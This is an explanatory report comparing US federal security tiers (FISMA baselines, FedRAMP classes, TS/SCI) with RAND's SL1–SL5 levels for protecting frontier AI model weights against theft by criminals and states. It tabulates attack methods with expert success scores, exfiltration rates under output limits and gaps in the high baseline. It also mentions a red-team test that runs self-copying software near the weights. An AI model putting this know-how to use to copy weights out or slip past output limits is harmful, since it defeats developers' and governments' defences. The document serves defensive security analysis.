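# Federal security baselines and RAND's weight-security levels for frontier AI models

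## Two ways to grade the security of a computer system

US federal agencies must grade the security needs of the computer systems they run. For most systems the grade depends on how much harm a loss of the data would do, but for systems that hold secrets it depends on how the government has classified the data. In 2024 RAND, a nonprofit that researches public policy, published a different kind of scale for companies that build the most capable AI models. RAND (2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level can withstand, from an amateur at SL1 to, at SL5, one of the world's most capable states running one of its top-priority operations.

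The federal grades and RAND's levels measure different things, so a system that ranks high on one scale does not necessarily rank high on the other. The federal grades also have assessors to check systems and officials with the power to refuse them, while RAND's levels have no one in either role. If a federal grade turned out to be equivalent to SL5, a government or a company could require SL5 by requiring that grade, which auditors already know how to check.

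### What a thief gains from model weights

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what it learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions. RAND put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes.

Producing a model's weights costs far more than running them. According to estimates that RAND cited in 2024, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data and research. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

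Theft is also hard to undo. A developer cannot cancel a stolen copy of its weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. Safeguards such as monitoring what users ask and closing abusive accounts work only on the developer's own servers. The thief can make more copies and retrain the model to remove the refusals its developer built in. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The examples were a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

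A state has particular reasons to want such a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compared stolen weights with stolen research methods. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to apply a stolen training method, whereas stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research and can also reveal some of the techniques used to make the model. The value of that capability to a state depends on the model. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND studies, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models might plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years, and gave biological weapons as an example of possible misuse. Nevo was speaking about RAND's 2023 interim report, so those two years have passed.

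Model weights are among the easier secrets for an AI company to defend. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not a terabyte of weights, and most people who use a model at work never need to read the weights directly.

### Grading by harm

The ordinary federal scheme is based on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which requires agencies to protect their systems, and on standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199, an agency rates a system's impact level as low, moderate or high based on the damage that would result if its data leaked, changed without permission or became unavailable. High means severe or catastrophic damage, such as major financial loss or loss of life.

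These definitions do not include the attacker. NIST told agencies to consider threats separately, when they assess the risk to a system as a whole.

The impact level then determines which safeguards the agency starts with. These safeguards are called security controls, and examples include logging who opened a file and screening staff before they get access. NIST catalogues the controls in SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) selects three sets of controls from that catalogue, called control baselines, one for each impact level. The agency then tailors its baseline by adding controls that its circumstances call for and removing those that do not apply, with a written reason for each removal.

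Some circumstances are so common that a central body publishes the additions and changes in advance, as an overlay. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), includes one for systems rated low on all three counts. It specifies controls against insiders, including some that NIST reserves for moderate or high systems. An agency can thus add protection against a particular kind of attacker without changing the system's impact level, so two systems with the same rating may have quite different defences.

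After the agency has put its controls in place, assessors check them, and a senior official acting for the head of the agency decides whether to grant an authorization to operate, which allows the system to run. By granting it, the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf, having judged that risk tolerable given what the agency needs the system for. An official can reasonably authorize a system that a determined foreign intelligence service could break into.

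The baselines make some assumptions about attackers, which NIST stated openly. It listed insider threats, classified information and advanced persistent threats among the conditions that the baselines do not address. Advanced persistent threats are skilled, well-funded attackers, usually backed by a state, who pursue one target over a long period. An agency facing any of these conditions probably needs further controls. An AI developer guarding its weights against a leading state faces at least two of the three.

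### Grading by classification

FIPS 199 does not cover classified information or national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence, military or classified purposes. Grading these usually starts with the marking on the data, which also reflects a judgement about harm. Officials mark information Top Secret, for example, when its disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage to national security.

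The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets the rules for national security systems. CNSS (2022) adopted NIST's control catalogue and FIPS 199 but set its own rules for categorizing systems and choosing baselines. The Defense Department adds its own rules, including a separate scale for cloud services. On that scale, Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive unclassified data and IL6 covers data up to Secret. Intelligence agencies authorize the systems that hold Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), which is intelligence material restricted to people cleared and admitted to a particular compartment.

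People who write rules for classified systems have foreign intelligence services in mind, so these rules are closer to RAND's scheme than the ordinary federal baselines are. But a system's tier still depends on what it holds, so two Top Secret systems belong to the same tier even if a foreign state would spend a hundred times as much to get into one as the other.

### Grading by assurance

A federal agency that wants to use a commercial cloud service usually relies on FedRAMP, the government's programme for certifying such services. Its certification classes run from A to D, and Class D is the 2026 name for the class previously called High. A class indicates the level of assurance, "not the level of security or protection provided", so FedRAMP warns agencies not to assume that a Class D service is more secure than a Class B service.

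Assurance is evidence that safeguards exist and work, which is separate from how strong they are. If two cloud companies run identical defences, the one that gives the government detailed monitoring data all year can earn a higher class than the one that supplies much less. This evidence costs money to produce, and FedRAMP notes that many providers with "world-class security programs" stop at Class A or B to keep their prices down. Assurance and strength are still related, and FedRAMP allows agencies to use the class as a quick gauge of how much a provider has invested in security. But the agency still has to decide for itself whether the service suits the data it plans to store there.

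Assurance matters for protecting weights, separately from the strength of the defences. A developer may have excellent defences that nobody outside the company has examined, and a government that depends on them would have to rely on the company's own claims.

### Grading by attacker

RAND instead starts with the attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what an organization would probably have to do to secure a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. The answer changes with the adversary even when the asset stays the same. RAND sorts attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and a system at a given security level should withstand operations of the matching grade.

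RAND wanted fixed levels because general security frameworks had been moving away from them and leaving each organization to define its own requirements. That works well enough when the organization bears its own losses. But two companies can follow the same framework in good faith and end up with very different ideas of adequate protection, which is a problem when the losses could fall on everyone else.

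Claims made under this approach are hard to check. An assessor can establish whether a company screens its staff, but would have more trouble establishing that a leading intelligence service would fail to get in. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the top of the scale. RAND offered its lists of measures for information only, as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so no official certifies systems at SL4 or SL5.

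| Scheme | What sets the grade | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FISMA baselines | Harm from a loss of data or service | An official acting for the agency head |
| FedRAMP classes | Evidence that the cloud provider supplies | FedRAMP certifies; each agency decides on its own use |
| Defense Department cloud levels | Sensitivity and classification of the data | The Defense Department |
| TS/SCI systems | Classification and compartment of the data | The responsible intelligence agency |
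| RAND security levels | The attacker to withstand | Nobody formally; developers judge themselves |

### A payroll database and a weight file

Suppose an agency holds two things: a payroll database covering 100,000 employees, and a 1 TB file of weights from a frontier model.

*Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008), NIST's handbook for assigning ratings, recommends rating payroll data low on all three counts as a first guess. The confidentiality rating rises to high if the workforce includes possible targets of criminals or foreign intelligence services, because a leak of names, addresses and details of dependents could lead to deaths. In this example, the payroll system covers such a workforce. The weight file also rates high, because losing it would mean major financial loss and major damage to the agency's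 assets. Both systems are therefore high-impact and start from the same baseline.

States that want model weights may also want payroll data, as criminals do. According to Axios' *Chinese hackers breached U.S. payroll agency via SolarWinds* (2021), suspected Chinese state hackers got into the National Finance Center, a payroll agency inside the Department of Agriculture, through a flaw in commercial network software. The story came from Reuters, which relied on five people familiar with the matter, as The Hill's *US payroll agency targeted by Chinese hackers* reported. Payroll records help a foreign intelligence service work out who does what in a government.

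The two cases differ in how much effort the attacker puts into a single target. The finance center was reportedly one of several organizations that the hackers reached, and a state that can already exploit a flaw in widely used software can try it on one more target with little extra work. A frontier model's weights could justify a campaign built for that one target, with recruited employees, tampered hardware and months of preparation. Deciding whether stealing a particular file would be among a leading state's few top-priority operations requires a judgement about that state's priorities. The FIPS 199 impact level doesn't help with that judgement, because it measures the owner's loss, which can be very different from the thief's gain.

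The two systems also need different defences. At two kilobytes per employee, the payroll database is 200 megabytes. If the agency capped all outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, a thief could still remove the whole database in under half an hour, but would need about three months to remove the weight file. The cap could therefore be very valuable for protecting the weights, though it would give the payroll almost no protection. RAND included hardware-enforced limits on output among its measures for SL4, although its experts argued heatedly over how well they work and how much they burden legitimate users.

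### What it takes for a tier to match SL5

A federal tier corresponds to SL5 only if meeting its requirements gives good reason to expect an OC5 operation to fail. This test applies to every tier considered here. A tier has to be judged by what it requires of everyone in it. Some agency may well run a Top Secret facility whose defences go far beyond the rules, but that would be evidence about the facility rather than the tier.

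A tier could let an occasional operation through and still pass the test. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, whereas it says that a system at each of the four lower levels "can likely" thwart the matching attackers. Repeated attempts increase the risk, because a single successful operation is enough to steal the weights. If a system has a 90% chance of defeating each of five independent operations, the chance that it defeats all five is only 59%.

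Two weaker claims are easy to mistake for correspondence. One is that a tier is necessary for SL5, meaning that no system could reach SL5 without meeting the tier's requirements. Multifactor authentication is necessary for SL5, because RAND lists it at SL1 and each higher level includes everything below it, but having it does not show that a company can hold off a leading state. The same mistake is easy to make with the federal tiers, because RAND lists compliance with the FedRAMP High standards among the SL4 measures and protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI among the SL5 measures. The TS/SCI entry is one of eighteen at SL5, and another is the full set of controls from SL1 to SL4.

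The other weaker claim, that a tier is useful towards SL5, is easy to support. A developer preparing for FedRAMP certification has to document its systems and show that its safeguards work, and it would want those records for SL5 anyway. The certificate itself could still be unnecessary. An isolated network inside an intelligence agency that used no commercial cloud service would have no reason to hold one, however strong its defences were.

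## RAND's five security levels and the attackers they are defined by

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines the five security levels. It sorts attacking operations by their resources, lists the ways to steal a weight file, estimates which operations could use each one, and then specifies what a defender would need at each level.

RAND's main source was interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, and six were government specialists in information security for national security. The others were security professionals from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and specialists in insider threats. RAND also collected published cases of real attacks.

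### Five grades of attacking operation

RAND grades an operation by the people, time and money that go into it and by what the attackers already have when they start. The figures are upper bounds, and attackers in each grade can do everything that those in lower grades can.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
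| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover from a state, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | The same state support, with infrastructure and access built up over decades |

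The varied skills at OC4 and OC5 include recruiting informants and breaking into buildings as well as hacking.

These grades apply to operations, so one organization can run operations at several grades. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer whose weights interest a leading state may therefore face only OC4 operations if that state uses its OC5 operations on more important targets.

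From OC4 to OC5, the team grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. The budget covers only the operation itself, so it understates what a state can do. In RAND's example, an attack is estimated at $500,000 because that is the cost of buying or developing a way to run code through a flaw in the Chrome browser. A state that already has a way to do this can reuse it for much less.

OC3 covers two very different attackers, a criminal group with ten professionals and a single disgruntled employee. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. A developer has to stop both to reach SL3.

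Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used the same five grades of attacker to define five levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI models. These levels add measures to the levels for weights.

### Which attacks each grade could carry out

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to gain access to a weight file, in nine categories, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It includes a method if there was evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had been used secretly.

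They then scored each method for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point adds another 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores that RAND gave:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
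| Having zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting digital access to an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, so no fix for it exists.

These scores are for attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 defences, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks are needed to reach them. So the 5 for bribery does not mean that an OC5 operation has an 80% chance of stealing weights from a well-defended developer by bribing someone.

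Some of the scores apply to stronger systems, because when a method targets a specific defence, the experts assumed that the victim had that defence. They gave an OC5 operation a 60–80% chance of getting digital access to a network with no connection to the outside. A developer that relied on this isolation alone would therefore fall well short of SL5.

Of the 38 methods, 20 score a 5 for OC5, compared with nine for OC4 and two for OC3. Nine methods score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND counts eight in its text. They include planted job candidates, armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, in which a spy picks up secrets from sources such as a computer's electromagnetic emissions. A company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore all nine.

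The scores determined much of what went into each level. If a defence was meant to stop a particular method, RAND put it in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

The scores are RAND's rough judgments of where expert opinion centred, because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower grades. RAND thought it plausible that the assessments underestimate the threat, because the public record contains only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

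### What AI-found vulnerabilities do to the scores

The scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND put an asterisk beside seven methods that it thought could change very rapidly: the five attacks specific to AI systems, password cracking, and tricking staff. It did not mark either of the zero-day methods, but by 2026 AI models could find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

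AI tools can't raise OC5's scores for the two zero-day methods, which are already 5, but the scores for lower grades have much more room to rise. An amateur scores 1 for finding and using a zero-day, so under RAND's rule SL1 needs no defence against that attack. If AI tools raised that score to 2, some defences that now first appear at SL2 or SL3 would belong at SL1.

The larger effect is probably on criminal groups, which score only 2 for having zero-days at scale. According to RAND, scale matters because an attacker with 50 zero-days can defeat monitoring software and modest layers of defence that would stop an attacker with two. A group that used AI to find dozens of flaws would resemble an OC4 operation in this respect, and a system built to SL3 might no longer keep it out.

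Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, so the net change depends on how quickly they fix what they find. The scores for bribery, planted employees and break-ins do not depend on software flaws. At OC5, the scale may also hide a change, because a score of 5 covers everything above 80%. An attacker with ten times as many zero-days would still score 5 but could get through more layers of defence.

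### What SL3 and SL4 require

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and neither is meant to stop insiders. At SL1, a developer keeps its software updated and stores its weights mainly with a standard cloud provider. At SL2, it keeps weights only on servers, requires anyone who works with them to use a physical security key, and has an outside organization try to break in.

SL3 starts from the assumption that an attacker may already have an employee's access, so even authorized staff can no longer read the weights directly. RAND offered three ways for them to work instead:

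- They can use a few functions that the security team has checked, such as sending text to the model and receiving text back.
- They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

At most 100 people get the second kind of access, at most 50 get the third, and only 20 can copy the weights. These rules would disrupt research because popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights, so it fits none of the three arrangements.

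SL3 also introduces independent security layers. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. SL3 calls for two such layers, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, because state attackers have many zero-days and may defeat several layers in one operation. These numbers are based on expert judgement.

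At SL4, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights sit on physically isolated machines with only a few controlled connections to the outside. Those connections pass through simple, specialized hardware that can forward a request to the model but can't run arbitrary code. Physical constraints, such as low-bandwidth cables, limit how much data can leave.

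SL4 also includes confidential computing, when it is available. Encryption can protect weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to use them. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts them only inside a sealed area that holds the key and runs only code audited in advance. That code can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement. RAND added that the versions for AI chips in 2024 were immature and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

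The demands on staff rise too. An SL4 developer has about 100 people in security, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level attackers. It screens and monitors people with direct access to the weights as the Defense Department does with people who work with nuclear weapons. It also tests its own defenses by attacking them, for example by running software next to the weights that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service couldn't meet the SL4 storage requirements, though a more specialized service might.

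### What SL5 requires

An SL5 developer keeps every copy of its weights in one of two kinds of place. The first is a completely isolated network, where RAND expected training and some research to happen. Taking any information out of this network, even on paper, is rare and requires approval from several people.

Models that serve customers need a connection to the outside, so RAND proposed a new kind of hardware security module for them. Existing modules are tamper-resistant devices that store a cryptographic key and use it without releasing it. The new kind would store the whole model, answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would make it impossible to output the weights.

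RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left several design questions open. Large models run on many chips at once, for example, so the modules would have to exchange data quickly without creating a new way to leak the weights. A thief might also reconstruct the weights from a very large number of the model's answers. The module would not stop customers from misusing the model through its normal interface.

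Other SL5 measures cover physical security, staff and suppliers. Several armed guards protect the site at all times, and nobody works with the system alone, whatever their authorization. Inspectors check the equipment on the isolated network about once a week for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. The developer writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, and continuously vets any outside supplier of hardware. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection and help from counterintelligence specialists, because a state may threaten them or their families.

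SL5 also reduces reliability. If the system goes down, staff are not allowed to break a security rule to repair it, even when customers are waiting. If someone loses a key to the weights, nobody can recover the key or the data.

### How long a theft would take under the output limits

The three upper levels each limit how much data can leave. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB. RAND's example at SL3 is a server that releases 400 KB an hour. At SL4, yearly output must stay below a set share of the weights, such as 5%, or 50 GB here. At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network.

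A thief may not need the whole file. If the original stores each weight in 16 bits, a copy with 4 bits per weight is 250 GB and still performs decently. In some model designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size, or 100 GB in this example.

| Limit | Output per year | Full copy (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | Cautious estimate (100 GB) |
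|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |

On these figures theft seems to get faster as security improves. But the three limits apply to different things.

The SL3 limit covers only one of the three ways of working with the weights, so a thief could try another. It is also only an example, and RAND's other SL3 examples are looser. One allows each approved researcher 1 GB a month, with up to 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 could take 600 GB a year, or 60% of the file. Another of the examples limits total output to less than 1% a year, so a developer would have to choose between them. The 400 KB limit would rarely slow down someone reading results on a screen, because it allows about 890 bits per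 second and RAND estimated that a person can read no more than about 100.

The SL4 limit applies to all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside world combined, and hardware enforces it. An attacker who controlled every computer inside would still need 20 years to send out the full file.

SL5 keeps this limit because it includes everything in SL4. The 50 GB monthly limit covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including discs that people carry out. Each disc or other storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the weights, which is 10 GB here. To remove a full copy this way, a thief would need at least 100 discs, and several people would have to review and approve each one. The theft would take the 20 months shown in the table if the reviewers never noticed anything.

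The SL4 limit on output is a percentage of the model's size, so removing a full copy takes 20 years however large the model is. The SL5 limit is a fixed amount, so a full copy takes longer to remove as models grow. The two limits are equal for a 12 TB model, and the SL5 limit is tighter for larger ones.

The SL4 limit depends on the size a developer uses to calculate it. If the developer uses 5% of the cautious estimate instead of the full file, the limit falls to 5 GB a year, and stealing even 100 GB would take 20 years. RAND said the right percentage needed more research.

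### Where RAND put the federal standards

RAND drew on federal standards at all three of the upper levels.

| Level | Federal standard | Whom or what it is for | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information | The measures in the standard, or equivalent ones |
| SL3 | CMMC Level 3 | Defence contractors that face advanced persistent threats | The measures, once final; no formal assessment |
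| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Cloud services for federal agencies | Commensurate controls; certification optional |
| SL5 | TS/SCI protection | Compartmented intelligence | Equivalent protection; no government accreditation |

In each case the developer needs the safeguards but not the official approval that normally goes with them. A developer could therefore meet every item at SL5 without a government inspection. It could also hold a FedRAMP High certificate and still be far from SL4.

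RAND's summary lists contain 41 items for SL3 and 42 for SL4. A developer that met only the FedRAMP High requirement would have completed one of the 42 items for SL4, a level meant to defend against attackers with a hundredth of an OC5 budget.

RAND's placement of CMMC Level 3 also suggests that RAND expected less from the standard than its official purpose implies. The Defense Department designed it to counter advanced persistent threats, but RAND expected it to be useful against persistent attackers without state backing.

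RAND did not specify what protection equivalent to TS/SCI would involve. It cited the published specifications for SCIFs, the rooms approved for such material, and told developers to ask the government for the rest. Some of the other SL5 items, such as guards, may overlap with existing TS/SCI requirements, while others, such as the module that can't release a model's weights, are specific to AI.

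One of RAND's references to federal standards is wrong. RAND recommended that the tamper-proof case around that module meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), has only four levels. It is based on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, whose 2025 edition also has four, according to BSI's *Testing cryptographic modules in their field*. No laboratory could test a device to Level 6, so a developer following the recommendation would have to use Level 4 or ask RAND what it meant.

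Level 4 might not be enough. NIST wrote the standard for sensitive but unclassified information and named hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of the attackers it considered. It described the main goal of a security system as making any attack cost more than it could gain. If a state would spend $1 billion to steal a weight file, the theft would have to cost more than that. RAND doubted that meeting the standard would be sufficient and recommended asking national security agencies for specialized guidance.

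### How far the experts agreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting slightly more protection and some slightly less. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including OC5, to thinking that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation.

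If the first group is right, most of the measures RAND lists at SL4 and SL5 are unnecessary, but if the second is right, a developer could implement all of them and still have its weights stolen. RAND's lists are a compromise between these views, so they are weaker evidence about what would stop an OC5 operation than their detail might suggest.

The SL5 list is an estimate of the minimum a developer would need to meet the level's definition, and RAND expected to correct it over time. A federal tier could therefore match every item on the list without meeting the definition.

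The most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those that would slow down work or change a company's culture. For example, some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company sharply cut the number of people with access to them, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a level than on which of them contributed most to security, so a developer that can't afford them all can't tell which ones it could safely leave out.

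RAND said SL5 was out of reach in 2024. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several SL5 measures still had to be developed, although RAND had left out anything that needed novel research or might prove impossible. It expected some of the work to take years and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force has since begun to turn the level into a detailed draft standard.

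## The FISMA high baseline

The high baseline is the largest of NIST's three sets of controls for ordinary federal systems. An agency that kept a frontier model's weights on an unclassified system would almost certainly start from it, because losing the weights could do severe harm. The protection it gives depends on what the controls require of every agency and what they leave to each agency's judgement.

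### Who has to follow it

FISMA makes agencies responsible for their own systems and for any that a contractor or other organization runs on their behalf. FISMA and a circular from the White House's Office of Management and Budget together require agencies to use a minimum set of controls from NIST's catalogue.

The duty therefore depends on whose system it is. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers and serves private customers has no duty under FISMA, however dangerous the model. The same developer would come under FISMA if it ran a system for an agency. The agency could then leave most of the work to the developer, but NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* reserves authorization for a federal official.

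Private companies may also adopt the baselines voluntarily. A developer that did so would get a long and well-understood list of safeguards, but nobody outside the company would have to check them or accept the remaining risk.

### From categorization to authorization

Suppose a government office tests frontier models before release, and a developer lends it a copy of a model's weights. The office stores the copy on its own servers, along with its test results and login records.

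The office first rates each type of information for confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings are one reasonable set:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High | Moderate | Low |
| Test results | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Login records | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Whole system (highest in each column) | High | Moderate | Low |

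The weights rate high for confidentiality even though the office doesn't own them, because NIST counts harm to other organizations and to the nation. If someone altered the office's copy, the office might reach wrong conclusions about the model, but it could compare the copy with the developer's original. If the copy became unavailable, the developer could send another, though the tests would run late.

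FIPS 200, NIST's standard on minimum security requirements, sets the whole system's impact level at the highest of its three ratings, a rule known as the high-water mark. This system has at least one high rating, so it is high-impact and starts from the high baseline. NIST uses the high-water mark because the three kinds of harm depend on each other. For example, an intruder who can alter the software that controls access may soon be able to read the weights.

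The office then tailors the baseline, and the low availability rating may allow it to drop some controls. NIST lists 39 controls that support only availability, such as backup sites and emergency power. The high baseline contains 35 of them, none of which are in the low baseline. The office could drop all 35 if its risk assessment supported this and the change did not weaken the protection of security data such as password files. This would leave 335 of the original 370 controls, and the system would still be high-impact.

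Tailoring also covers controls that the system inherits. The office might rely on its building's guards and badge readers, and on its parent agency's staff screening. NIST warned that shared controls may not meet the needs of the most critical system using them, in which case that system's owner has to account for the shortfall. If the building mostly houses moderate-impact systems, its physical security could be too weak for the weights.

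Many controls also contain blanks for the agency to fill in. For example, one requires agencies to scan for known vulnerabilities but lets them choose how often. Two agencies can therefore meet the same control with very different amounts of work.

Assessors then check the controls. According to NIST, they have traditionally marked each one as a pass or a fail, although a single failure may not affect the protection the organization needs. A more serious problem for weights is that a system could pass every control and still be vulnerable to a state using an attack that none of them covers.

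Finally, an official decides whether to authorize the system, and can do so before all known weaknesses are fixed. The agency keeps a plan of action and milestones, which lists those weaknesses and when it intends to fix them. Monitoring continues after authorization.

If this were a national security system, the office would follow CNSSI 1253 instead.

### What high adds to moderate

The high baseline contains 370 controls and the moderate baseline 287, including control enhancements, which strengthen or extend a basic control. Both figures come from adding up NIST's tables. myctrl.tools' unofficial guide to the catalogue, *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, also gives 370.

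The totals date from 2020. NIST (2025) updated the catalogue in August 2025 but did not change the baselines, so the three new controls and enhancements listed in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* are optional at every impact level.

Many of the 83 controls that the high baseline adds to the moderate one have little to do with theft. The largest group, with 12 controls, is contingency planning, which includes restoring a system after a disaster. Of the 83, 15 support only availability, while just two support only confidentiality, both of them about erasing storage media.

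Most of the others serve more than one purpose, and some would clearly help to protect weights. At the high level, an agency has to:

- watch accounts for unusual use and monitor privileged users more closely
- make encrypted traffic visible to its monitoring tools
- screen the developers of the system
- protect equipment against tampering
- have an independent team try to break in

RAND's scale introduces outside penetration testing much earlier, at SL2, whereas NIST requires it only in its high baseline. NIST's catalogue also includes red-team exercises, which imitate a real adversary's whole campaign, but none of its baselines requires them.

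### Five matters that decide whether weights get out

NIST's catalogue is much larger than the high baseline. For each of the five areas below, it contains stronger controls that no baseline includes, so an agency uses them only if it chooses to or another rule requires them.

| Matter | In the high baseline | In the catalogue but in no baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Screening, training, separation of duties, monitoring of privileged users | Approval by two people for chosen actions |
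| Outbound data | Blocking connections by default, monitoring traffic | Preventing exfiltration, limiting covert channels |
| Isolation | Isolating security functions and chosen components | Hardware-enforced separation, one-way links |
| Supply chain | Supplier reviews, inspections, tamper protection | Tracing components' origins, custom-building critical parts |
| Physical access | Access control, alarms, monitoring of equipment areas | Continuous guards, protection against electromagnetic leakage |

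**Insiders.** The agency decides how deeply to screen people and which duties to separate. It must also run an insider threat programme, which NIST requires of the whole organization regardless of its systems' impact levels. But a single administrator could still have enough access to copy the weights, and monitoring might reveal the theft only afterwards. Requiring two people to approve each copy could prevent the theft. RAND goes further at SL5, where nobody works with the system alone.

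**Outbound data.** A high-impact system blocks network connections unless the agency has approved them. This makes it harder to send data to an unknown server, but the baseline doesn't limit how much data an approved connection can carry. A thief who controlled an approved connection running at one gigabit per second could send out a 1 TB file in a little over two hours. Sending the same file would take 20 years under RAND's example of an SL4 limit.

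The catalogue has a control for limiting the bandwidth of covert channels, which are ways of leaking data through something not meant to carry it, such as the timing of a computer's responses. An agency could combine this with the control on exfiltration and its own cap, but it could also meet the baseline without either control.

**Isolation.** When NIST chose the baselines, it assumed that systems would be on a network. The high baseline requires an agency to isolate some components from each other, but the agency chooses which ones and can separate them with ordinary network equipment. The agency doesn't have to disconnect the system from outside networks.

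An agency that disconnects its system from all networks may end up with fewer controls. NIST gave remote access and boundary protection as examples of controls that the agency could then remove. The number of controls is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to steal from a system.

**Supply chain.** All three baselines require agencies to inspect equipment for tampering, but each agency decides which equipment to inspect and when. Checking a few servers once a year could meet this requirement. RAND's SL5 measures include weekly inspections of equipment on the isolated network, because a state might alter a device before delivery or during a repair. Tracing each component to its source would help protect against tampering before delivery, but the high baseline doesn't include this.

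**Physical access.** The high baseline calls for alarms, surveillance equipment and extra monitoring wherever the system is housed. An agency can control the entrance with locks and card readers instead of guards. These measures are probably adequate against a burglar, but RAND estimated that an OC5 operation would have a 60–80% chance of succeeding with an armed break-in at an ordinary company. The baseline also does not cover electromagnetic leakage or sweeping rooms for bugs.

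An agency that took every control in the right-hand column would have a much stronger system, but its impact level would still be high.

### What NIST assumed about attackers

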